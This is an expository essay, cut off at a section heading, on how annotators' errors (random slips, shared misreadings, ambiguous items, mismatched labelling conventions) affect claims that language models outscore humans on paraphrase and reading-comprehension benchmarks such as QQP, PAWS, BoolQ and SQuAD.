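# Overseeing AI Models That Outperform Their Human Annotators When the Annotators' Errors Are Unknown

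## Annotators, reference labels and the kinds of error

Data annotation means attaching answers to examples so that a computer program can be trained or tested on them. For language models, which read and write text, the examples are passages, questions and sentences. Annotators are the people who supply the answers. Many are crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, and some are linguists or other specialists.

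Annotators' mistakes mattered less when models made many more. On several tests of reading comprehension and paraphrase, models now match the recorded answers more often than people do. Anyone supervising such a model has to rely on judgments that may be worse than the model's own, without knowing which ones are wrong. How well this supervision can work depends on what kinds of mistakes the annotators make, which depends on how the answers were produced.

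### From an item to a reference label

An item is one example together with the question to answer about it. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019), which presents a collection of language tests, includes an item from a reading-comprehension dataset called MultiRC. In a short story, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One says she can't come because she is sick, but all five turn up. The question is "Did Susan's sick friend recover?", and the reader marks each of several candidate answers as true or false. In the dataset, "Yes, she recovered" counts as true and "No, she didn't recover" as false.

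A paraphrase item is shorter, with two sentences and a yes/no question about whether they mean the same thing. In *PAWS*, a dataset that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built from reshuffled sentences, the recorded answer for the pair "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" is no.

The true label is the correct answer to an item, whether or not anybody knows it. Some papers call it the oracle label. The reference label is the answer that a dataset treats as correct, usually one annotator's answer or a majority vote (the answer that most of several annotators gave). Annotator accuracy is the share of items on which an annotator gives the true label. Nobody can calculate it from a dataset, because a dataset holds only reference labels.

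Developers use reference labels both to train a model and to test it. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the reference label slightly more probable. The algorithm repeats this for thousands of items. During testing, the model answers items it has not trained on, and its accuracy is the share of its answers that match the reference labels. Neither step uses the true label, so a wrong reference label in the training set teaches the model a wrong answer, and one in the test set causes a correct answer to be counted as a mistake.

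Much of the evidence on the two tasks comes from eight datasets. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of SuperGLUE, describes SQuAD, MRPC and QQP, and the SuperGLUE paper covers MultiRC, BoolQ and ReCoRD.

- SQuAD: questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer is a stretch of the paragraph.
- MultiRC: paragraphs from seven domains, with questions that draw on several sentences at once. Any number of the candidate answers may be true.
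- BoolQ: yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer.
- ReCoRD: news articles, each with a statement from which one name is missing. The reader picks the name from those in the article.
- QuALITY: multiple-choice questions on long stories and other texts of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.
- MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus: 5,801 pairs of sentences from online news.
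- QQP, Quora Question Pairs: over 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, each marked as duplicate or not.
- PAWS: 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, often in a different order.

The labels in these datasets were produced in quite different ways. For QuALITY, contributors wrote and checked the questions after reading the whole text (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, *QuALITY*, 2021). For MRPC, Dolan and Brockett (*Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, 2005) started with 13 million sentence pairs from clusters of news stories and used software to narrow them down. Two judges then read each remaining pair independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two judges agreed 84% of the time on average, which surprised Dolan and Brockett because they thought the task was too loosely defined for such high agreement.

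In PAWS, five annotators judged each sentence pair, taking about 24 seconds per judgment. Zhang and colleagues then derived more labels by rule, which a user of the data could easily miss. If sentence A paraphrases both B and C, the pair B and C is added to the dataset as a paraphrase, although no one judged it. If A paraphrases only one of them, the pair is added as a non-paraphrase. The rule saves labour, but it also copies any mistake in a judged pair into the pairs derived from it.

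### Supervision beyond a fixed dataset

Scalable oversight refers to methods for reliably supervising a model that is better at the task than its supervisor. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A test set whose annotators are less accurate than the model is a small, simple case of this problem.

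Language models are often trained on people's preferences instead of reference labels. A person reads two outputs and picks the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which output people will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer the same sort of wrong answer, the reward model learns that preference too, and training pushes the language model toward such answers.

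### Four kinds of error

Statisticians who work on surveys have long treated an answer as a measurement with error in it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this over to annotation. They write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

Y(i,j,t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

Here μ is the true label and the other three terms are errors. The term β is error caused by the item, such as an obscure sentence that every reader finds difficult. The term ρ is error caused by the annotator's lasting traits, such as missing expertise or a habit of preferring one answer. The term σ is error caused by temporary conditions, such as tiredness, distraction or noise in the room. With yes/no labels, the sum is best read as a way of sorting the causes of error, since the terms can't literally be added together.

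Separating the terms matters because adding annotators affects them differently. Momentary slips differ from person to person and tend to cancel in a vote. Personal habits also tend to cancel if the annotators have different ones. But annotators recruited in one place and trained on the same page of instructions may share a habit, and then ρ is as harmful as β.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, instead classify disagreements by their cause. They found ten causes and grouped them under uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. Together, the two schemes suggest four kinds of problem with a label.

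Random errors are mistakes that annotators make independently of one another, so different annotators usually make them on different items. For example, the BoolQ question "is barq's root beer a pepsi product" comes with a passage stating that the Coca-Cola Company bottles the drink. An annotator who reads the passage, knows that the answer is no, and clicks yes has made a random error.

Shared error, which some papers call systematic error, is a mistake that most annotators make on the same item. In the example of Susan's party, a hurried reader could find the sentence about the sick friend, see that she cannot come, and answer that she did not recover. Other hurried readers would stop at the same sentence and make the same mistake. The same can happen with paraphrases. One PAWS pair uses almost the same words to make opposite claims: "Although interchangeable, the body pieces on the 2 cars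 are not similar" and "Although similar, the body parts are not interchangeable on the 2 cars". Anyone who skims the pair can miss the difference. Skimming is also a hazard with long texts. Pang and colleagues report that annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of the QuALITY questions.

A hard item does not always produce shared error. If annotators find a yes/no item so hard that they guess evenly, extra votes do not change how likely the majority is to be right. Extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong when fewer than half of the annotators would get the item right.

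#### Ambiguous items

An ambiguous item has no single right answer, so careful people disagree about it. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) collected up to 21 judgments per item on whether an interviewer had paraphrased a guest. In one item, the guest remarks that maybe the money will help, and the host replies "It can't hurt, let's put it that way". Nine of twenty annotators called this a paraphrase. The reply can mean roughly what the guest meant, or it can mean that the money won't do much, and even a careful annotator can't determine which reading is right.

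The classic evidence that carelessness does not fully explain such splits comes from a related task, natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Dolan and Brockett describe a full paraphrase as inference that holds in both directions, so whatever divides people over inference should also divide them over paraphrase. The example of Susan's party also involves an inference, from a story to an answer.

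Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair. The raters moved a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false, given the first) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

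If disagreement is noise around one true label, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump. To test this, they set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest: a single bell curve, and a mixture of as many bell curves as the data supported. They then checked which model better predicted the held-out ratings. For most pairs, one hump was enough. For about 20% of pairs, there was a second hump with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the mixture used extra humps, these generally improved the predictions. The raters had split into two camps, and a new sample of raters would split the same way. For one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

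Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because isolated sentences give them too little context. Disagreement rose as they added context, with the variance of the ratings increasing from 0.34 for bare words to 0.41 for full sentences and 0.56 for a whole paragraph. Longer texts also tire people, which could account for some of the rise. But tiredness should widen a single peak in the ratings and would not by itself create a second, and the evidence for second peaks was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with bare words. They call the result preliminary, which seems right. The 20% figure is also limited, because it describes short pairs chosen to balance the possible answers and is weak evidence of how much of SQuAD or MRPC is ambiguous.

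Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, would stop calling differences between annotators' labels "disagreement", since the word suggests that only one side can be right. Plank calls them "human label variation" and keeps "error" for things like slips of attention. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise treats variation as part of how people understand language. Plank's view implies that dataset creators should publish every annotator's answer instead of only the winning one. Plank concedes that separating errors from meaningful variation is an open challenge.

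Dataset builders have often discarded items on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues kept a PAWS sentence pair for their experiments only if at least four of the five annotators agreed. They excluded a pair made up of "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music?" and the same question with the centuries swapped, because three annotators said the two differ in meaning and two said they do not. The questions could mean the same thing, since difference is symmetrical, but each also seems to ask what is peculiar to the century it names first. If a dataset keeps an item like this, it still records one answer, but "annotator accuracy" on that item has no meaning.

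#### Mismatch with the labelling convention

A labelling convention is the rule, often unwritten, used to assign a dataset's labels, and it may differ from the ordinary meaning of the task. Under MRPC's loose convention, judges decided whether two sentences "mean the same thing" at a high level. They accepted a pair in which one sentence reports that Charles Prince became Mr. Weill's successor and the other adds that Prince was his longtime confidant. A strict reader would reject the pair because of the added fact. Dolan and Brockett chose the loose rule deliberately, since a strict one would have left them with nearly identical sentences. They also tried to spell the rule out with checkboxes and lists of permitted differences, but found that agreement between the judges got worse in most cases.

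The convention in QQP is harder to identify. Quora explains in its announcement, *First Quora Dataset Release*, that the site wants one page for each logically distinct question, and that two wordings are duplicates when they have the same intent. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) needed instructions for crowdworkers who would relabel QQP pairs. They had no access to the material behind the original labels and could not find a short rule that reproduced those labels. Pairs from the random sample they print show why such a rule is hard to find.

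| First question | How the second question differs | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you prepare for a job interview?" | It concerns the asker's first interview | duplicate |
| "How do you know if you're in love?" | It adds mere attraction as the alternative | duplicate |
| "What are the best resources for learning Ukrainian?" | It names Turkish instead | not duplicate |
| "What's a good way to make money through effort?" | It wants the money with little effort | not duplicate |

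The two duplicate labels make some sense if duplicates are questions that the same page of answers would serve, but much less if they are questions that mean the same thing. An annotator who applies the ordinary meaning of "same" will mark the job-interview pair as different, as will most colleagues, and all of them will be scored as wrong against the dataset's labels.

This is hard to tell from shared error by looking at the labels alone, because in both cases a group of people agree with one another and disagree with the recorded answer. But hurried readers of Susan's story have misread it, while the strict reader of the interview pair has read it correctly and is answering a different question from the one Quora had in mind. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a related mismatch. When they converted their slider ratings back into categories, their raters' majority answer matched the original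 reference label on only 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Part of that gap comes from the conversion, and part presumably comes from asking different people a differently worded question.

The kinds also leave different traces in the votes.

| | Five annotators | Fifty annotators | One true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually a clear majority for the true label | An overwhelming majority for it | Yes |
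| Shared error | Often a clear majority for a wrong label | An overwhelming majority for it | Yes |
| Ambiguous item | Often 3 to 2 | Still divided | No |
| Mismatch with the convention | New annotators agree with one another | They still contradict the reference label | Yes, once somebody states the rule |

Someone who does not already know the answers cannot tell a four-to-one vote for the truth from a four-to-one vote for a common misreading.

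### What more annotators can repair

Suppose that five annotators answer a yes/no item, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when five, four or three of them are right. The chances of these outcomes add up:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942

If five annotators are each wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, the reference label chosen by majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. With eleven annotators the figure is 98.8%, and it approaches 100% as more are added. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 with juries in mind, and it is the best argument for majority voting.

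The average accuracy can also stay at 80% while varying between items. Suppose 10% of the items are traps, like the party story read in haste, on which each annotator is right only 30% of the time. For the average to be 80%, annotators must be right on 85.6% of the remaining items (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.856 = 0.80). On any given item, they still answer independently of one another. The five-person majority is then right on 97.6% of ordinary items and 16.3% of traps, or 89.5% of all items.

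| Annotators per item | All items equally hard | One item in ten a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| 51 | over 99.99% | 90.0% |

With traps, accuracy rises slightly above 90%, peaks at eleven annotators and then falls back towards 90%, the share of items that are not traps. As annotators are added, accuracy on ordinary items soon approaches 100%, while accuracy on traps, which a small group sometimes gets right by luck, slowly falls towards zero. Adding forty more annotators per item would make these labels slightly worse.

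Nor would the usual signs of quality give the traps away. Two annotators chosen at random agree on 68% of items when all items are equally hard, and on about 74% when one in ten is a trap. The data with the worse majority labels show the better agreement, because annotators who fall into the same trap agree with each other. Discarding contested items helps less than one might hope. Under the PAWS rule of keeping only items on which at least four of five annotators agree, 0.9% of the surviving labels are wrong if all items are equally hard. With traps, 6.7% are wrong, and more items survive the filter. (These figures belong to the invented example, and are no estimate for PAWS itself.)

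### Errors of unknown rate and location

In the example, somebody set the number of traps by hand. With real annotators, nobody knows the error rate (the share of labels that are wrong) or the location of the errors (which labels are wrong). A researcher who knew only the rate would know how far to trust a total, but not which items to remove from the training set. If the location were known, a specialist could correct the bad items.

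QQP comes with neither. The data description in the notebook *Quora Question Pair Analysis* tells users to treat the labels as "informed" but not fully accurate, a consensus that is reasonable on the whole but may often not hold for individual items. In *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) looked for labels that seem wrong and soon found some. For example, "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" are labelled as different questions, as are "Is there any difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola?" and a question asking what that difference is. They see such cases as a sign of subjective labelling and leave open how common they are.

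Checking labels by hand works on a small scale. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how models handle long texts, reuses 202 QuALITY questions on 20 stories, after corrections and deletions where the annotation was faulty. The labelled part of QQP has 404,290 pairs, and one person working at the PAWS pace of 24 seconds a judgment would need about 2,700 hours to check them all once. A second crowd of similar annotators would catch many of the slips but repeat most of the shared errors, and in the ambiguous pairs there is no error to catch. Statistical methods that estimate annotators' accuracy from their pattern of agreement have to assume something about how errors coincide. In the example with traps, assuming that errors are independent would give an estimated accuracy of about 84% from 74% agreement, when the true accuracy is 80%.

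People usually settle a disagreement between a model and an annotator by asking someone who knows better, but this doesn't work when the model is the more accurate party. Suppose a model marks the two bird questions as duplicates, but the annotator did not. The annotator may have made a mistake or followed an unwritten convention. For example, if each question originally came with its own photograph, the two would need separate pages and the label would be correct. The model may also be wrong. The dataset records only the disagreement, and the model loses a point for it.

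## What it means for a model to outscore its annotators

A model outscores its annotators when it agrees with the reference labels more often than a human baseline does. Researchers get this baseline by hiring people to answer some of the test items and scoring their answers against the same labels. Public leaderboards then rank the people alongside the models. A model that ranks above them does not necessarily read better than people do.

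A model may outscore its annotators because it is right more often than a hurried crowdworker. It may instead have learned the labelling convention from thousands of training examples, while the people in the human baseline had to guess it. Or it may exploit patterns in the data that have nothing to do with the task. For instance, if most sentence pairs that share all their words are paraphrases, a model can score well by counting shared words without working out what either sentence means.

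These explanations can all hold at once, for different items, but they lead to different predictions. If the model is right more often, experts who look into its disagreements with people should mostly side with it. If it has learned a convention, its lead should depend on how many of the dataset's labels it trained on. If it relies on an irrelevant pattern, its accuracy should drop sharply on new items that break the pattern.

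### Paraphrase on GLUE

In 2019, Nangia and Bowman measured how well people do on all nine GLUE tasks, including QQP and MRPC. Crowdworkers read a page of instructions and practised on 20 examples, checking themselves against the reference labels. Those who got at least 65% right could go on to the main task, which paid about $17 an hour on average. Five workers labelled each item in a random sample of up to 500 from the test set, and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

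The main model in the comparison was BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers had fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on that dataset's own labels, which covered about 364,000 pairs for QQP and 3,700 for MRPC.

People beat the best models on six of the nine tasks and averaged 87.1 against BERT's 80.5, but they lost on both paraphrase tasks. The table gives accuracy and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs someone marks as paraphrases that have that reference label) and recall (the share of pairs with that label that they find).

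| | QQP accuracy | QQP F1 | MRPC accuracy | MRPC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people | 80.4 | 59.5 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| BERT, all training labels | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| BERT, 5,000 labels | 82.2 | 61.0 | – | – |
| BERT, 1,000 labels | 77.8 | 55.8 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| BERT, 500 labels | 75.4 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 80.7 |
| *Only items on which all five people agreed:* | | | | |
| People | 89.4 | 74.1 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
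| BERT, all training labels | 92.5 | 78.0 | 88.9 | 92.7 |

The human F1 on QQP is very low, implying that of the pairs that either the crowd or Quora considered duplicates, the two agreed on only 42%. The corresponding figure for BERT and Quora is 56%. The nine-point gap in accuracy is also too large to attribute to sampling error from using 500 items. Wang and colleagues report that by July 2019 the best model's average over all nine tasks had reached 88.4, which was also above the human average.

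BERT's lead on paraphrase depended on how many labels it had trained on. With 1,000 QQP labels it trailed the crowd, with 5,000 it was slightly ahead, and with the full set it was far ahead. On MRPC it was behind with 1,000 labels and ahead with 3,700. We would expect this if BERT was learning a convention that the crowd had to infer from 20 examples. It isn't proof, because more examples also teach a model the task itself, which people already know from everyday life.

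Nangia and Bowman favour the convention explanation, partly because they had trouble finding a short rule behind the QQP labels. Two more pairs from their sample seem to follow opposite rules. In one, the first question asks for the best and affordable resorts in Goa and the second asks for affordable and safe beach resorts there. Quora labels this pair "duplicate". In the other, the first question asks which European countries give Indian citizens mostly free university education and the second asks which countries give Indian students free education. Quora labels this pair "not duplicate", although in both pairs one question adds restrictions that the other lacks. A subtle rule may separate the two cases, and a model could learn it from 364,000 pairs. But the labels may also differ only because two of Quora's annotators had different habits, which would leave the model no rule to learn.

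They then recomputed the scores using only the items where all five workers agreed. They reasoned that workers split on an item either because the instructions give no clear advice on it or because it is hard. Since BERT had a large training set, they argued, unclear instructions could not hurt it, and it should lose points only on the hard items. Without the split items, BERT gains 3.2 points on QQP and 3.5 on MRPC, while people gain 9.0 and 9.4. They take the larger human gain as support for the claim that vague guidelines had lowered the human scores.

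This claim seems slightly too strong. Selecting items by the annotators' agreement will raise their score under any of the three explanations, since it removes the items on which they were most evenly split. A fairer comparison would also have removed the items on which BERT was unsure. The human lead on MRPC in this subset is 1.3 points, or at most six or seven items, since the subset has no more than 500. This shows little more than that humans and BERT perform similarly on MRPC.

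On QQP, people still do worse than BERT in the same subset. All five workers gave the same answer and contradicted the reference label on 10.6% of these items, while BERT contradicted it on 7.5%. So on at least 3.1% of the items, BERT matched a label that all five workers contradicted. The workers may have shared an error or used a different convention from Quora's, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because nobody reviewed the disputed pairs to decide who was right. The experiment shows that BERT predicts Quora's labels better than briefly trained crowdworkers do, but not whether it is better at telling when two questions mean the same thing.

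Some of the lead could also come from how Quora assembled the pairs. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) describes three clues to the QQP label that are unrelated to meaning: how often the first question appears in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both. Such clues were critical in a public competition to predict the labels. A crowdworker who sees one pair at a time can't use them, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs could at least learn which questions recur. Varying the number of training labels, as Nangia and Bowman did, doesn't distinguish learning these clues from learning a convention, since both take many labels.

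### What PAWS revealed about QQP scores

PAWS directly tests whether a model has learned one irrelevant pattern, that questions with the same words are paraphrases. In QQP, only about 1,000 pairs of questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model trained on QQP can ignore word order and still do well on it. Ignoring word order fails on the reshuffled pairs that Zhang and colleagues put into PAWS.

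BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done almost as well. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training set, BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its score on QQP stayed at 90.5%. A version of BERT that mostly ignored word order therefore got the same QQP score as one that usually took it into account.

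Zhang and colleagues also trained a much cruder model, which represents a sentence only by its words and adjacent pairs of words. It scored 83.2% on QQP, above the 80.4% of Nangia and Bowman's crowd, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test sets. The same model scored 29.0% on PAWS, so its higher score on QQP does not show that it understands questions better than people do.

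BERT's failure on PAWS shows that a model can outscore people on a paraphrase test without being better at recognising paraphrases. This doesn't mean that BERT's whole lead on QQP came from word counting, since pairs with identical words are rare in QQP and BERT beat the crude program by seven points.

Models soon outscored people on PAWS as well. Wang and colleagues left the Wikipedia part of PAWS out of SuperGLUE because BERT scored 91.9% on it, while their human baseline was 84%. That baseline looks low, however. In the original annotation, individual workers agreed with the majority of their group 94.7% of the time on Wikipedia pairs. That figure is inflated because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority, but it suggests that different workers with different instructions might have matched or beaten BERT. Wang and colleagues call their baselines conservative and say the scores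 depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried.

PAWS may also contain a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues generated candidate pairs either by swapping words or by translating a sentence into German and back. On Wikipedia, annotators judged 88% of the swapped pairs to be non-paraphrases and 95% of the back-translated ones to be paraphrases, so a model that could recognise how a pair was made could label most pairs correctly without understanding them. Zhang and colleagues also labelled 656,000 extra pairs solely by how they were generated, and training BERT on these first raised its accuracy from 90.4% to 91.9%. That gain could come from extra practice with word order as easily as from a shortcut. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), which tests paraphrase models on many kinds of sentence pair, gives some reason to suspect a shortcut. It reports that models trained to do well on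 PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, seemed naive and overconfident on other tests, where they called many pairs with different meanings paraphrases. Large language models seemed to judge paraphrases more sensibly than their PAWS-X scores had suggested.

#### Asking experts who was right

None of these comparisons determines whether the model or the label is right when they disagree on a particular item. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked this for a sample of 160 PAWS pairs in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They combined the answers of four large language models, including GPT-4, without training any of them on PAWS. The combined answer differed from the reference label on 36 pairs. Two of the researchers then judged those pairs without seeing either answer and discussed the ones they disagreed on. Their final judgments matched the models' answer on 10 pairs and the label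 on 26.

On PAWS, the reference labels were still more reliable than these models. The labels are a harder standard to beat than a human baseline, because each one came from five votes and passed a filter for agreement. At least ten of the 160 labels were wrong, possibly more, since nobody rechecked the pairs on which the models and labels agreed.

Nahum and colleagues pooled PAWS with three other datasets, giving models the task of judging whether a text is faithful to its source. They scored several models against the original labels and then against the corrected ones. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while that of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%. Correcting the labels therefore reversed the two models' ranking. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a dataset's labels, including some that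 are wrong.

The way the labels were corrected somewhat exaggerates the size of the reversal. A label could change only where the combined models had disagreed with it, so every correction moved the labels towards the models' answer. GPT-4 was one of those models, so it was bound to gain an advantage that DeBERTa did not have. But the two experts did not know which answer was the models', so the corrections themselves did not come from this bias.

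The same study shows how much a human baseline depends on who the annotators are. Nahum and colleagues also hired ordinary crowdworkers with minimal screening, three per item, who agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. Even when all three called a text faithful, it was unfaithful according to both the original and the corrected label in 38% of cases. Almost any model would outscore these workers, so outscoring them would be little evidence of a model's ability.

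### Reading comprehension on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

When SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, people scored well above models on its reading tasks. BERT scored 77.4 on BoolQ against a human 89.0, and the gaps on MultiRC and ReCoRD were similar or larger. Four years later, models were ahead. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) collected the leading scores and asked whether they justified the word "superhuman". The scores below are accuracy for BoolQ, F1 for MultiRC and ReCoRD, and exact match for SQuAD, which counts an answer only if it is the same text as a reference answer. For SQuAD, they give only the size of the lead. Unlike SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 includes some questions that have no answer in the passage.

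| Dataset | People | Best model | Model's lead | Source of the human score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | 3.4 | Majority of five, on 100 items | $23.75 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | 7.8 | Majority of four | Unknown |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | 4.7 | Crowdworkers, on all 10,000 items | $3.60 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | – | – | 8.3 | One person against the others | $9.00 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | – | – | 4.1 | Majority of about five | $10.50 |

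Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody has good evidence for or against superhuman performance on these tasks. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

#### Different test items

People and models often answered different sets of items. On BoolQ, the human score comes from 100 of the 3,245 test items, while the models answered all of them. Using a random sample doesn't bias the human score, but it does make it less precise. With 100 items, a score of 89 could easily be six points too high or too low, which is more than the model's lead of 3.4 points.

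The objection doesn't hold for ReCoRD, because people answered the whole test set. It is less clear whether it holds for MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues list the human score as covering the full test set, but Wang and colleagues note that the score comes from an earlier release containing only part of the current test set.

#### Different ways of scoring people

A majority vote of five annotators usually scores higher than a single annotator, but not all human baselines use a majority vote. The SQuAD 1.1 baseline compares one worker's answer to each question with the other workers' answers. This probably understates what people can do. Two careful readers may mark "New York" and "New York City" as the answer to the same question, and exact match counts that as a mistake. A model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of reference answers can learn where annotators tend to end their answers, which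 is a labelling convention.

A defender of the models could cite SQuAD 2.0, where the best model led by 4.1 points even though the human answer was decided by majority vote. BoolQ and MultiRC also compare one model with a panel of people, which, if anything, favours the people.

#### Low pay

Declerck and colleagues reasonably suggest that low pay produced careless work, but across these datasets higher pay did not go with better performance. They single out ReCoRD, which paid $3.60 an hour. SQuAD 1.1 workers were asked to finish five questions in two minutes. The ReCoRD workers earned the least and came within five points of the best model, while the BoolQ workers earned more than six times as much and still trailed the best model.

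A better reply is that the importance of pay depends on the question. To find out whether a model reads better than people can at their best, researchers should pay annotators well and give them time. But someone supervising a model with ordinary crowdworkers wants to know whether it outperforms those workers, and for that purpose a baseline of rushed, poorly paid people may be quite realistic.

#### Faulty reference answers

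One BoolQ item asks "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel". The passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer is "true". A MultiRC item asks how old an art collector was when he died. The article says 81, but the reference labels mark "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" as incorrect. Another MultiRC item asks which two people a pair of characters plan to murder, and its labels mark "Bruno's father" alone as correct, along with the answer that names both victims. Declerck and colleagues say that cases like this last one are very frequent in MultiRC.

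Faulty answers lower a careful model's score just as they lower a careful person's, so they favour the model only if they are predictable. The error in the murder item may well be predictable. If MultiRC regularly accepts partial answers, a model can learn to accept them, while a person will reasonably reject them. It is hard to see what a model could learn from the art collector item. Declerck and colleagues picked their examples by hand and did not count how many errors are predictable, so this objection identifies a way for models to gain an unfair lead without showing how much of the lead it explains. The objection is most plausible for MultiRC, where people do worst and the examples are most damaging.

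Each of the five leads is open to at least one objection, but no single objection applies to all five. That models lead on every dataset despite these different flaws is some evidence that they outperform humans. The evidence is weaker, though, because nearly all the flaws put the humans at a disadvantage.

#### Evidence from models with less training on the labels

ChatGPT is arguably one of the more informative models in Declerck and colleagues' paper, although they set it aside because it scored below humans. Without fine-tuning, it scored 86.8 on BoolQ, compared with 89.0 for the crowd and up to 92.4 for fine-tuned systems. It was also about 20% worse than the best systems on SQuAD 2.0. The systems that beat people were those trained on the dataset's own labels, which may explain their higher scores. But ChatGPT may also have been worse at reading comprehension, so the comparison is suggestive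 at best.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) tested whether high SQuAD scores carry over to harder questions. Crowdworkers followed the SQuAD procedure, but had to keep rewriting each question until a model trained on SQuAD got it wrong. The strongest of the three models used was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT with an exact-match score of 86.9 on SQuAD. It got the question wrong on 44% of the workers' attempts. The questions it got wrong borrowed less wording from the passage than SQuAD questions do, with the longest run of shared words averaging two words instead of three.

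On those questions, people scored between 72 and 74 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. RoBERTa reached 41.0 even after training on other questions of the same kind. Some of this gap comes from how Bartolo and colleagues selected the questions. They chose ones that RoBERTa had failed on, and dropped any that none of three further people could answer. The experiment therefore can't show that people were better readers in general, but it does show that a model with a very good SQuAD score could be far behind people on questions that differ mainly in how they are written, much as BERT was on PAWS.

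### Why developers stopped reporting these scores

By early 2025, developers of new models rarely reported results on GLUE or SQuAD. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers regard such tests as saturated because scores have levelled off near or above the human baseline and people blame the remaining errors on bad labels. Developers then move on to harder tests, so the old leaderboards mostly compare people with fine-tuned systems from before 2023 and provide little information about the general-purpose models that came later.

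Vendrow and colleagues checked whether the remaining errors came from bad labels. They gave 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0 to leading models of January 2025, without fine-tuning, and inspected by hand every question that any model was marked wrong on. They threw out 86 as badly written or too open-ended and found a wrong reference answer for four more. One discarded question reads "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowdworker had apparently changed "is" to "isn't" so that the passage would no longer answer it. A system fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 could learn that clumsy negations usually mean "no answer", and would then be marked correct on this question when a sensible reader might not be.

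The models disagreed with the reference answers on an average of 56 of the 250 original questions, even after allowing for differences in wording. They made an average of about 10 mistakes on the 164 questions that remained after cleaning, so faulty questions and labels accounted for 82% of their apparent errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three mistakes on the cleaned set, and OpenAI's o1 made five at its highest setting. Both models now have much stronger successors.

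This is the best evidence that general-purpose models read SQuAD passages very accurately, and more accurately than their scores against the original labels suggested. It also confirms that the bad labels had obscured some real mistakes by the models. The cleaning would have missed any question on which all the models agreed with a wrong reference answer. Vendrow and colleagues did not have people answer the 164 cleaned questions, so there is no human score to compare with Claude's three mistakes.

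## How label errors limit the measurement of a better model

Vendrow and colleagues could score models fairly on SQuAD because they first removed the faulty questions by hand. Most test sets keep their errors, which can distort scores. On a yes/no task, simple arithmetic gives the size of the distortion for a given share of wrong labels, and the result depends heavily on whether the model's mistakes match those in the labels.

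### Errors that have nothing to do with each other

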